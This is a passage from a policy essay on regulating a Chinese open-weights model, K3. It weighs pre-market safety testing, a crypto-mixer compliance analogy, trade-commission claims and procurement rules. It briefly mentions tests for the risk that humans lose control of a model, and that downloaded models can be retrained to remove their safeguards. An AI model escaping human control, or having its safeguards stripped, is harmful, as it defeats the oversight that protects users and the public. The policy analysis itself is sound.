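Just Security proposes testing every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, for its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and for the risk that humans lose control of it. A model could enter the US market only if it passed, and the government could withdraw it if later tests found a fault. NIST, a US standards agency, has already done a preliminary analysis of K3, so officials can evidently test a Chinese model without its developer's help. China requires foreign and domestic developers to submit their models for a content review before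 offering them to the public.

Testing has an advantage over sanctions for theft because it assesses how dangerous a model is, which can't be judged by whether the model was stolen. Testing also has wider agreement than sanctions, since Anthropic supports it for both open and closed models and the companies accepted "proportionate safeguards" in their letter. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body under government supervision, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. The proposed Great American AI Act would instead have a federal centre oversee a network of approved auditors.

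This scheme works poorly for open weights, however. Withdrawing K3 from the market would stop hosts from offering it, but unlike with a closed model, users could still run downloaded copies. They can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, so a pass for the original is little evidence that the altered version would pass. Testing would help most before publication, but an American agency cannot make a company in Beijing wait for the results. The agency could still tell American hosts which models they may offer, which would affect nearly the same companies as sanctions.

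The mixer market gives some reason to think that a workable standard keeps more lawful users than a ban does. Railgun, a rival to Tornado Cash, began checking deposits against lists of stolen and sanctioned funds in 2023. Its share of Ethereum mixer transactions grew from 13 percent in 2022 to 71 percent in 2025, according to Wu and Bear. Nadler and Schär had proposed a similar system, in which honest users could choose to disclose where their money came from. An AI model that had passed a test could reassure a cautious bank in much the same way. But much of Railgun's growth came while Tornado Cash, its main competitor, was under sanctions, so the threat of punishment may have helped the standard succeed.

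For the theft itself, Just Security suggests that companies go to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can keep goods out of the country if they infringe patents, copyrights or trade secrets. The company would have to prove its case, which is fairer to the accused than a listing. But the claim could fail, because a model's answers may not be secret or protected. A federal appeals court also held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission has power over physical goods but not files sent over the internet, so Anthropic could hardly use it to block a download.

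Procurement rules avoid most of these problems. A government can choose its own software without proving theft, showing that weights are property or telling private citizens what they may read. The proposals in Congress to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies and the Pentagon would also influence private companies, because one that sells to the government may not want to maintain two versions of its product. Such rules would be a reasonable answer to the fear of hidden flaws in sensitive systems. They would do less about distillation, since Moonshot earns little or nothing from the US government and could keep selling to everyone else.
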